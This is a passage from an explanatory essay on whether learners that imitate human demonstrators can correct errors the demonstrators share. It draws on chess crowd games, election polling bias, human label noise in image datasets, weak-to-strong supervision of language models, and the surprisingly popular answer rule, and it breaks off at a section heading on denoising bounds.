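Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicts people's moves with 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, a much larger model that uses search. If a program can guess more than half of people's moves, people evidently have a lot in common, but much of this is shared knowledge rather than shared error. For example, almost everyone who loses a queen recaptures if they can, which is nearly always the right move.

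Suppose players make a good move on 70 of 100 turns. One program could predict 57 moves correctly by matching 57 of the good moves and none of the mistakes. Another could match 42 good moves and 15 of the 30 mistakes. Both are 57% accurate, but only the second predicts any of the mistakes. To measure shared error, researchers would have to look at the mistakes alone and count how often players in the same position make the same one.

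A mistake can be predictable without being shared by other players. Maia-3's predictions get noticeably worse when its input leaves out the game's earlier positions. Monroe and colleagues reason that players form plans and reveal weaknesses as a game goes on. If so, Maia-3 may predict some mistakes from signs of one player's plans or weaknesses, and a different player might not make them.

### The World against a champion

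In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player of his generation, faced an even larger team in 2025, of about 143,000 people (Michigan Public, 2025). They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game so that memorised openings are of little use. The game ended in a draw after about 32 moves, when the team forced the same position to occur three times. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that Carlsen called the team's play "very, very sound" but suggested that it had not chosen the most enterprising options.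 A plurality vote might be expected to play this way, since an unusual move rarely gets the most votes, whether it is a blunder or brilliant.

Most members of either team would have lost quickly on their own, but the teams' success is poor evidence that counting votes cancels independent errors, because the voters didn't judge independently. The 1999 match was a consultation game, in which teammates may discuss their moves. In 2025, members could debate each move before voting, as Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* describes. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* adds that the team had "mentor advisors" and each side had 24 hours per move.

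Discussion can correct an error that most of a team shares, which voting alone can't do. If one strong player sees that a rook is bait and explains why, thousands of people who would have taken it may change their minds. But one persuasive, wrong analysis can also create a shared error among people who would otherwise have made different mistakes, or none. In both cases, the 143,000 voters represent far fewer separate judgements, and a draw with Carlsen may reflect the skill of the team's best analysts more than that of its average member.

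By the end, the voters didn't agree on a goal. Newswav's *Epic 46-day chess match that pitted Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people* reports that players in the website's chat appeared split over whether to force the draw or keep playing and risk losing.

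## Do shared errors survive aggregation outside chess?

Betting, polling and photo labelling allow cleaner tests than the online matches against Kasparov and Carlsen. In these tasks, people mostly answer separately and there is an accepted right answer, so researchers can check which errors remain after averaging or voting.

### Football fans and the favourite

Bookmakers use a point spread to make uneven games worth betting on. If the spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than 7. A bet on the underdog pays if the underdog wins, or loses by less than 7. A well-chosen spread makes the two bets about equally good.

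*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a betting experiment that ran through a whole season of American professional football. Fans bet over $20,000 against point spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage. For example, if a team was likely to win by about 7 points and the spread was 10, the underdog was the better bet. The crowd still chose favourites more often than underdogs.

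Even bettors who knew that the spreads worked against favourites went on preferring them. Experience didn't help either, since the preference grew stronger over the season. Simmons and colleagues think this fits the way fans explained their wins and losses, which rewarded them for following their intuition. A fan might credit a win to good judgement and blame a loss on a freak fumble.

When fans estimated the point difference instead of picking a side against the spread, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. In the example, estimates scattered around 7 mostly fall below the spread of 10, so most of them favour the underdog. The fans evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it when picking a side. Perhaps they found it hard to judge who would beat the spread and answered the easier question of who would win.

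The error came from each fan's choice, not from counting the votes. If every fan had first estimated the margin and then compared it with the spread, most would have bet on the underdog and the majority would have been right. So a program trained on the bets would learn to back favourites, but one trained on estimates from the same kind of fan would not.

The experiment shows that a shared error can survive warnings and feedback. It does not measure how often fans share a costly error in ordinary betting, because the researchers chose spreads on which intuition would fail. Against fair spreads, a preference for favourites would cost fans very little.

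### Polls of the same race

An election poll averages several hundred answers, and news sites then average the polls. The margin of error that pollsters usually report, about 3.5 percentage points either way for 800 people, covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the reported margins imply. The pollsters' 95% intervals contained the actual result for 88% of presidential polls, but only 73% of Senate polls and 74% of polls for governor.

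Errors this large could arise because single polls are noisier than the formula assumes, in which case averaging them would still work, or because all the polls of a race miss in the same direction. To tell these apart, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each race a bias common to all its polls, plus extra scatter for the individual polls, corresponding to $b$ and $s$ in the formula for the error of an average. They first tried the model on simulated polls without any bias, and it wrongly found a bias of only about 0.2 points. In the real polls, the average size of the common bias was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races.

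Shared bias limits how much averaging can improve Senate polls. By a rough calculation that assumes the biases follow a bell curve, about half of a poll's expected squared error is shared by all polls of the same race. Averaging seven polls, about the number there were per race, lowers the typical error from 3.7 points to about 2.8. Averaging a thousand would still leave about 2.6.

The polls didn't lean towards either party across all the races, so the bias came from something that varied between elections rather than from a lasting fault. When a state's Senate polls overestimated one party, its presidential polls tended to overestimate the same party, with a correlation of 0.50.

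Polls probably share errors partly because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout skews all their estimates. They also correct in similar ways for people who don't respond. For instance, supporters of the candidate who is behind are less likely to answer, and most pollsters don't correct for that.

The estimated size of the common bias depends on some choices in the analysis. In this model, a firm's habitual lean towards one party adds to the scatter, not to the common bias. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, also warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. If many voters change their minds at the end, all the polls will miss in the same direction, even though each was right when the pollster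 took it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that errors were about as large one month before an election as one week before. A gradual change of mind is therefore an unlikely explanation, but voters could still have changed their minds on the last day.

### Sixty polls in 2024

The 2024 presidential election is an even clearer case. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed its polls in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. In the last two weeks of the campaign, 36 firms published 60 national polls, which missed the margin between the candidates by an average of 2.6 points. The average is still 2.5 points if errors in the Democrats' favour count as positive and errors in the other direction count as negative.

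The two figures could only be this close if nearly all the error was in the same direction. The second figure is also the error of the average of all sixty polls, so averaging them was only a tenth of a point better than picking one at random.

The polls that year were nevertheless accurate by historical standards. These errors are in the margin between candidates, and a 2.5-point error in the margin is only about 1.25 points in a candidate's share, close to the presidential figure for 1998 to 2014. State presidential polls were more accurate than in any election since 1944.

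The polls also agreed unusually well. In the swing states, the standard deviation of their margins was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Some observers suspected that firms were herding, or adjusting their results to match their competitors' results. A firm that herds should publish results closer to the polls that came before its own than to those that came after. Pasek and colleagues found this pattern at only one firm.

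They think it more likely that the firms had come to use similar methods. Many now adjust their samples to match the electorate's demographics and its vote at the last election. In an experiment with the raw answers from several dozen polls, the unadjusted polls leaned towards the Democrats by 8.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Matching them all to the same demographics nearly halved the standard deviation, to 4.0, but left an average lean of 5.5 points. Anyone judging the adjusted polls by how closely they agreed would have overestimated their accuracy.

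Part of the remaining error in 2024 came from turnout. Most polls assumed voters would be distributed much as in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Donald Trump and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden. Republicans in Republican areas were also less likely than their Democratic neighbours to appear in the polls.

Pollsters can't simply subtract the lean, because it varies between elections. National polls overestimated the Republican margin by 3.0 points in 2012, then the Democratic margin by 1.0 in 2016, 3.7 in 2020 and 2.5 in 2024. A correction based on the 2012 error would have increased the 2016 error from 1.0 to 4.0 points, while one based on the 2020 error would have reduced the 2024 error. Pasek and colleagues leave open whether polls have acquired a lasting lean or lean only when Trump is on the ballot, as he was in 2016, 2020 and 2024. In the congressional elections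 of 2018 and 2022, when he was not, the lean was less than a point and changed direction.

### Random mistakes in the training data

Much of the research on mistakes in training data uses networks that recognise images. Each training image has a label naming what it shows, and the network learns to predict the labels.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed that neural networks can learn despite many independent mistakes. They added 100 random labels for every correct one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels, about 11 were right and about 10 went to each wrong digit. A network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of new digits.

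A network needs many labels to detect a lead as narrow as 11 votes to 10. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. In most of these experiments, each image appeared many times with different labels, so the data contained something like a vote on every image. But when the researchers attached the random labels to other images of digits, the results were essentially the same. This supports the idea that a network can pool answers across different cases, as a chess imitator has to do.

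They also concentrated the mistakes by making one wrong label increasingly common for each digit, with 20 random labels per correct one. This did little harm until that wrong label was about as common as the right one, which is when a plurality vote would also begin to fail.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching theorem. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels and the mistakes spread evenly over all the wrong ones. With unlimited data, certain networks then become as accurate as any classifier can be, provided that the share of wrong labels is below

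$$\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For ten digits, the limit is 90% wrong labels. At that share, every label is equally common, so the right one has no lead. In Rolnick and colleagues' most extreme mixture, about 90 labels in 101 were wrong, or just over 89%.

Throughout, a labeling mistake could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on how that digit was drawn. A 4 that looked like a 9 was no more likely to be labeled 9 than a clear 4 was.

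### Human mistakes at the same error rate

People's labeling mistakes depend on the image. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected real labeling mistakes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Three paid online workers labeled each of the 50,000 training photographs without conferring. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote of the three, with a random pick when all three differed, was wrong 9% of the time.

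So the vote halved the error rate, but it should have done better. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and had spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the vote would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. All three workers would have agreed on the same wrong label for about three photographs in the whole set. The published percentages imply that they did so for about 240. (A few of these may be photographs where the official label is the mistaken one.)

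Wei and colleagues then made artificial labels with the same error rate as the human ones and the same confusions between classes. If workers had labeled one truck in ten a car, the researchers also labeled one truck in ten a car, but they picked those trucks at random instead of using the ones that had misled people. They trained the same kind of network on each set of labels and tested it on photographs with correct labels.

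| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy after human mistakes | Accuracy after random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | none | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker only | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The network lost less than one percentage point when 9% of the labels were wrong at random, but about five when people had made the same number of mistakes. It even did worse with 9% human mistakes than with 17% random ones. The researchers constructed the labels in the last row to make the test difficult, and no real crowd would produce them, but the first three rows show the same pattern.

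The difference arises because a network can learn to predict some human mistakes from the photograph, but not random ones. It can memorise a random mistake for one photograph, but that doesn't lead it to make the same mistake on similar new ones. Human mistakes are concentrated on blurred, ambiguous or misleading photographs. If most people mistake a certain kind of truck for a car, the network can learn to do the same, and will then mislabel new trucks of that kind. Wei and colleagues also observed that networks memorised wrong labels more readily when people had supplied them.

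The penalty depends on the training method as well as on the mistakes. In the hardest case, standard training did 9 points worse with human mistakes than with random ones. For Divide-Mix, one of several methods designed for unreliable labels, the difference was only 0.3 points, and another such method did slightly better with the human mistakes. A model therefore doesn't have to learn the full shared error in its training data, though these methods do more than copy the labels.

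With CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, standard training did only 1.2 points worse with human mistakes than with artificial ones. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label that workers chose most often was wrong. The artificial labels reproduced the confusions between classes, so they presumably contained these popular mistakes too. That would make the two sets of labels about equally harmful, so the small gap doesn't mean that people shared fewer errors on CIFAR-100.

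Some of the mistakes in CIFAR-100 are also debatable. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but the workers were more likely to choose "man". A network that learned to predict "man" would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

### One weak teacher instead of a crowd

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI language models to study learning from a single teacher. They wanted to know how people might supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

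They first trained a small model on questions with correct answers. The small model then answered new questions, mistakes included, and a much stronger model trained on those answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

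$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the strong model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

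On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

These students improved on their teacher for a different reason than ChessFormer 1000 did. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from other text, and the teacher's answers mainly had to show it which task to apply that knowledge to. The results are therefore poor evidence about what averaging alone can do, but they are relevant to how a model treats systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues write that their teachers' errors are much harder to deal with than uniform label noise because they depend on the question. Like the misleading photographs, the questions a small model gets wrong have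 something in common that a strong student can learn. Copying such errors would explain at least part of the gap that remained.

Human teachers could be harder to improve on than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may not have learned the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, including human mistakes, which would make it easier for them to copy the teacher. The experiment was also easier because GPT-4's training text already contained many good human answers to questions of this kind.

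A follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), analyses the same situation mathematically. For tasks that sort answers into classes, it finds that the weak teacher's quality and the student's training objective are the main limits on how well the student can do. Too much training hurts the student's performance because the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions the student can beat the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The theorem needs those assumptions to exclude cases where the student disagrees with the teacher and the teacher is right.

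### Errors that language models share

Language models learn from text written by many people, including false claims that many of them believe. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models at the time often gave the popular wrong answer.

More recently, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

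The average model was right only about 75% of the time, and the majority vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so Manrique and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But if models of this average quality had made independent errors, their vote would have been right on at least 98% of the questions, so shared errors eliminated more than half of the possible gain.

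The researchers also stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

This test measures errors that models share with each other, which don't necessarily come from people. A few of the hardest questions were about a specific resolution that the models never received, or a court ruling too recent for their training data. The models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a plausible-sounding concrete option instead.

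## Can a learner correct an error that most demonstrators share?

A learner that has only people's choices to learn from can't distinguish a popular mistake from a popular right answer. Imagine two worlds in which 60% of people answer B to a question and 40% answer A. In the first, A is right and most people share a misconception, while in the second, B is right and most people know it. The data are identical, so any deterministic rule gives the same answer in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. A random rule that picks A with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time.

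More records or a larger network would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. Trusting the majority can still work well over many questions if majorities are usually right, but a learner can't confirm that from the choices alone. To correct a shared error, it needs more information, such as who made each choice, what people expected others to choose, how people tend to go wrong, or what happened afterwards.

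### Specialists who write more

Besides the vote that cancels independent mistakes, Abreu and colleagues describe what they call skill selection, a way for a learner to do well when non-experts share a misconception. It relies on people writing mostly about what they know. A lawyer comments on points of law more often than other people do, so most of the text on a legal question may be right even if most people are wrong about it.

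Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for this with two demonstrators, here called Ada and Bruno. In situation $x$, let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be the shares of the records that come from each of them, and $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ their expected rewards. A perfect copy that samples at temperature 1 earns

$$g_a(x)\,r_a(x) + g_b(x)\,r_b(x).$$

The shares add up to 1, so the copy's advantage over Ada is $g_b(x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$, and its advantage over Bruno is $g_a(x)\,(r_a(x) - r_b(x))$. To transcend, the copy needs both to be positive on average over the test situations. Adding them gives the theorem's condition:

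$$\text{average of } \big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g_a(x) - g_b(x)\big) > 0.$$

Suppose half the questions are about law and half about medicine. Ada is right on 90% of the legal questions and 30% of the medical ones, and Bruno is the reverse, so both average 60%. If each writes 80% of the records in their stronger field, the copy is right $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78$% of the time, without lowering the temperature. If each writes half the records in both fields, the condition fails, consistent with Proposition 1.

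A positive average product is necessary but not sufficient for the copy to beat both demonstrators. Suppose Ada is right 80% of the time on every topic, Bruno is right 60% of the time, and Ada writes 70% of the records. The average product is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, which is positive, but the copy is right only 74% of the time and would do better to ignore Bruno. The copy beats both exactly when the two separate inequalities hold, meaning that each demonstrator is more accurate than the other on average when we weight the situations by that person's share of the records.

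To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues used the same kind of invented facts as in their experiment on independent errors. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the real names with fictional ones. The result had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each demonstrator a different accuracy on each topic. A demonstrator with accuracy $s$ on a topic wrote down a fact from it with probability

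$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, demonstrators never write about topics they know nothing about, and at $\alpha = 0$ they write about all topics equally. The researchers tried values from 0.8 to 1. With enough demonstrators, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts, and it did better at higher $\alpha$.

Abreu and colleagues conclude that varied expertise helps when non-experts share misconceptions, but their experiment doesn't seem to test this. As in the earlier experiment, they replaced facts a demonstrator didn't know with corrupted versions, and neither the paper nor its appendix describes a step that would give several demonstrators the same false version.

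Whether the demonstrators share an error makes a large difference. Suppose one demonstrator in 100 knows a topic perfectly, the other 99 know nothing about it, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. On average, each of the others states a false version of a fact one fifth as often as the specialist states the fact correctly. If the false versions all differ, the right version is five times as common as each of them. If all 99 share one false version, it is almost 20 times as common as the right one. The right version is then more common only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.99.

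The theorem covers shared mistakes, since at temperature 1 it doesn't matter whether the wrong answers agree. But the two-worlds argument still applies to skill selection, because the learner never finds out who the specialists are. The learner does well because the specialists have written enough to make the right answer common in the records, so it would still reproduce a widely repeated misconception.

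### Combining facts from different people

Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that no single demonstrator could answer. One demonstrator might know who wrote a certain film and another which prize that writer won, but no demonstrator knows which prize the film's writer won. They use the term "skill generalisation" for a model answering such questions by combining what different demonstrators know.

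They trained a language model with a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one demonstrator's knowledge. On two-step questions that crossed from one demonstrator's knowledge to another's, the model was right 34% of the time. Always giving the most common answer of the right type scores 20%. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write down the intermediate step first raised it to over 60%. The researchers point out that writing down that step turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is then something that at least one demonstrator knows.

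Their explanation is that a learner prefers the simplest way to fit its data. Memorising every two-step fact takes one entry per fact, or 80,000 here. Storing the single facts and combining them takes one entry per single fact, or about 54,500, plus a fixed overhead for learning to combine them. The learner should therefore combine facts unless that overhead is large. The 34% suggests that real networks follow this preference only loosely.

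In principle, a model could detect a shared error by combining facts. If most people write that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the text also includes the fact that the state legislature meets in Harrisburg, a model could detect the conflict. This experiment can't show whether models do that, because for simplicity its demonstrators made no false statements.

### Estimating who is skilled

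If the records show who made each choice, a learner can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that demonstrator $i$ acts well in situation $x$ with probability $q_i(x)$ and otherwise acts at random:

$$f_i(y|x) = q_i(x)\,f^*(y|x) + \frac{1 - q_i(x)}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

Their program is not given the best policy $f^*$, anybody's skill $q_i$, or any rewards. It adjusts its estimates of the policy and the skills until the records are as probable as possible. People whose choices often match the estimated best policy get a high $q_i$, and their choices then count for more in estimating that policy.

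This works quite well on real people. The researchers sorted Lichess players into five groups by rating and gave the program king-and-pawn endgames without the ratings. Its skill estimates put the groups in the right order, though they ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. Another test used demonstrations from six people who steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven selections of these operators, the program averaged 66.4, compared with 61.6 for a standard imitator. On the full set of demonstrations, both scored 78.0.

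In a test with three simulated specialists, each perfect at one of three small tasks, whether the method beat the best specialist depended on how often the specialists acted at random outside their own task. At 90% of the time, the program earned an average reward of 0.80 and the best specialist 0.58. At 50%, the program earned 0.86 and the best specialist 0.90. Better demonstrators left less room for improvement, and the program's own errors became noticeable.

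All the mistakes in that test were random, as the formula assumes. When people share a mistake, the method can class the only people who are right as incompetent. Suppose A is the better of two options, but six of ten people always choose B and the other four always choose A. The method compares two explanations. If B is better, the six are perfect and the four are guessing, which gives the records for each question a probability of $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16. If A is better, the four are perfect and the six are guessing, which gives a probability of $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64. The method therefore favors the wrong explanation by four to one after one question and by about a million to one after ten.

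*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for shared mistakes. In its model, every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, but in different proportions. Differences between demonstrators therefore help show which actions belong to the same policy. If Ada, Bruno and Carla make one doubtful capture 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and another in about the same proportions, both captures probably belong to the same policy.

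The records still can't show whether that policy is the good one, because they fit just as well if Carla is the expert and Ada the novice, as in the two-worlds argument. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check the program's verdict on five actions, and they report that a single check works about as well. So very little outside information can be enough, provided the choices can already be sorted into two groups from the records.

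They tested the method on simulated robots. A fully trained controller supplied the good actions and a half-trained one supplied the bad actions. Six demonstrators each mixed the two. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, so a vote would have chosen the bad action in nearly every situation. On a walking robot called Ant, their program scored 5,932, while Beliaev and colleagues' method scored 1,377. A program that trained on the good actions alone scored 5,542.

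This is impressive, but the program had more help than the expert's checks:

- It practised in the simulator after studying the records. Before that practice, only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good in the harder test really were, because demonstrators of such similar skill are hard to tell apart.
- During the practice, the researchers told it what proportion of the actions to treat as good, and they set this to the true average. Someone with real data wouldn't know that figure.
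- All the bad actions came from one controller. People's shared mistakes are unlikely to fall into a single bad policy that everybody mixes in.

### What people expect others to say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

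One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they know it as a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and most of those who say no know they are in a minority. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

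Prelec and colleagues compare this with asking whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They work out what perfectly rational respondents would say if they knew how the vote would split in each possible world, but not which world they were in. For Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% if it weren't. For Columbia, the figures are 67% and 17%.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
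|---|---|---|
| Right answer | no | yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions. The votes and confidence ratings are the same, so no method that uses only these can get both questions right. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that votes and confidence are compatible with any answer being the right one, even with unlimited respondents who all reason perfectly.

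The rule works for such respondents because an answer would get more votes if it were right than if it were wrong. People who are unsure whether it is right predict a vote between the two, so on average they underestimate the vote for the right answer.

The rule also outperformed majority voting with real respondents. Across 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made 21.3% fewer errors. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, partly because most predictions about general knowledge were close to an even split and so added little information.

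Voting can magnify a shared bias, as it did with the artworks. People know that most art is cheap, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar piece expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect accepted "expensive" once about a quarter of the votes supported it.

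The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and Prelec and colleagues note that it gives the best answer on the available evidence, which may be misleading. It also depends on the minority knowing that it is a minority. Suppose 60% of people wrongly vote yes, 40% correctly vote no, and each group expects 90% of people to agree with it. The average prediction for yes is then $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 10 = 58$%. The actual yes vote of 60% is higher than predicted, so the rule wrongly picks yes.

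The main obstacle for imitation learning is that the records rarely contain demonstrators' predictions of what others would do. A chess player's moves, for example, don't show what she thinks other players would choose. Ordinary text sometimes does include such predictions. A writer who begins with "contrary to popular belief" gives both an answer and a prediction of what most people would say. A model trained to predict text may or may not use such remarks.

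### A model of how people go wrong

The surprisingly popular rule uses people's predictions to estimate roughly how they would vote if each possible answer were true. Researchers could also learn this from cases with known answers. Suppose a chess engine has checked many positions in which a rook looks free, and 90% of players take it when it is safe but only 60% when it is bait. If 60% of players vote to take the rook in a new position of this kind, that is good evidence that it is bait, and a learner with this data can reject the majority's answer.

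Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that any attempt to outperform people by learning what they want depends on a model of their mistakes. Predicting human behaviour more accurately only improves imitation. To do better than people, a program has to use the model of their mistakes to decide which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard.

Christiano illustrates the difficulty with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to work out, at least roughly, what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible series of observations. He considers even this version far from solved. The usual models treat people as rational with some noise added. He thinks this can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

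In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. We observe the behaviour $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

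Suppose a player captures the baited rook and loses her queen. She may have wanted to win and overlooked the reply, or wanted to lose her queen and planned it perfectly. Or she may have no goal at all and simply capture rooks. More games won't show which explanation is right, because each can account for everything she would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as possible. The sensible explanation has to specify both a goal and a set of biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. It also has a mirror image of similar length, in which the player wants the exact opposite but pursues it so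 badly that the behaviour is the same. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it can't get from observation. They think such assumptions can be found, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational and so must already share some.

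The problem is much milder in chess, because we can safely assume that players want to win. We then only have to model their mistakes, and an engine can identify many of those. In other fields, even a well-measured error may change over time, as the bias in the national polls did.

The common assumption of noisy rationality is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with random lapses. This assumption fails for the errors that most demonstrators share. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when someone repeats the same mistake, it distorts the inference about their preferences, since a consistent mistake looks like a preference.

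### Learning from results

Results can directly show which of the two worlds we are in, because choosing B turns out badly in one and well in the other. If players who take the baited rook go on to score 30 points per 100 games, and equally strong players who leave it alone score 50, then leaving it is better, even if most players take it.

Comparing the results of different choices corrects large errors much faster than small ones, because single results are noisy. With 100 games for each choice, chance alone typically produces a difference of up to about 7 percentage points in win rate, so a 20-point gap stands out. Detecting a 2-point gap equally well would take about 10,000 games for each choice.

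The records that Zhang and colleagues used for ChessFormer gave the result of every game at the end of the text. The model predicts each move from what comes before it, so it could not use the result to choose better moves. Copying only the winners would not be enough either. Strong players avoid the trap, but they also win for many other reasons, so their harmless habits would look as valuable as their good moves. A fair comparison of the two moves needs players of equal strength, or a program that tries both itself.

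A program that tries moves, by searching or by playing against itself, can also discover the result of a move that nobody played, which game records can't show. Leela Chess Zero learned from games against itself, and Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned indirectly from Stockfish's searches by training on the evaluations they produced.

Proofs and measurements can also correct shared errors in other fields. If a computer verifies every step of a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions even if most mathematicians expected the opposite. Weighing the ox at Plymouth would have exposed the error if all 787 visitors had misjudged its weight in the same direction.

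A learner can also imitate a program that calculates good decisions, which keeps human habits out of the data. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) did this for the scheduling problem of assigning patients to physicians when arrivals are unpredictable. One version of their demonstrator was told in advance which patients would arrive, and another planned for a range of possible arrivals. The learner did better when it copied the second, even though the first had more information.

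A demonstrator that knows the future may keep a physician free for a patient nobody else could expect. The learner sees the decision but not the reason for it, so it can't tell when to do the same. Learning from decisions that are best in hindsight can therefore introduce a systematic error of its own, which more such decisions wouldn't remove. Letting the learner ask for advice in the situations it reached helped mainly when the demonstrator knew the future.

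Results also have to come from something other than the crowd's opinion. If an answer's score is the approval it gets from human raters, and 60% of them share the misconception that B is right, B earns the higher score in both worlds. Training on that score would teach the learner the misconception, just as copying the raters' answers would.

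## How far above its demonstrators can denoising alone carry a model?

A learner that sees no results and can't tell which demonstrators are skilled can still remove scattered mistakes. The definitions Zhang and colleagues use imply a definite limit on how much it gains this way.

### The bound

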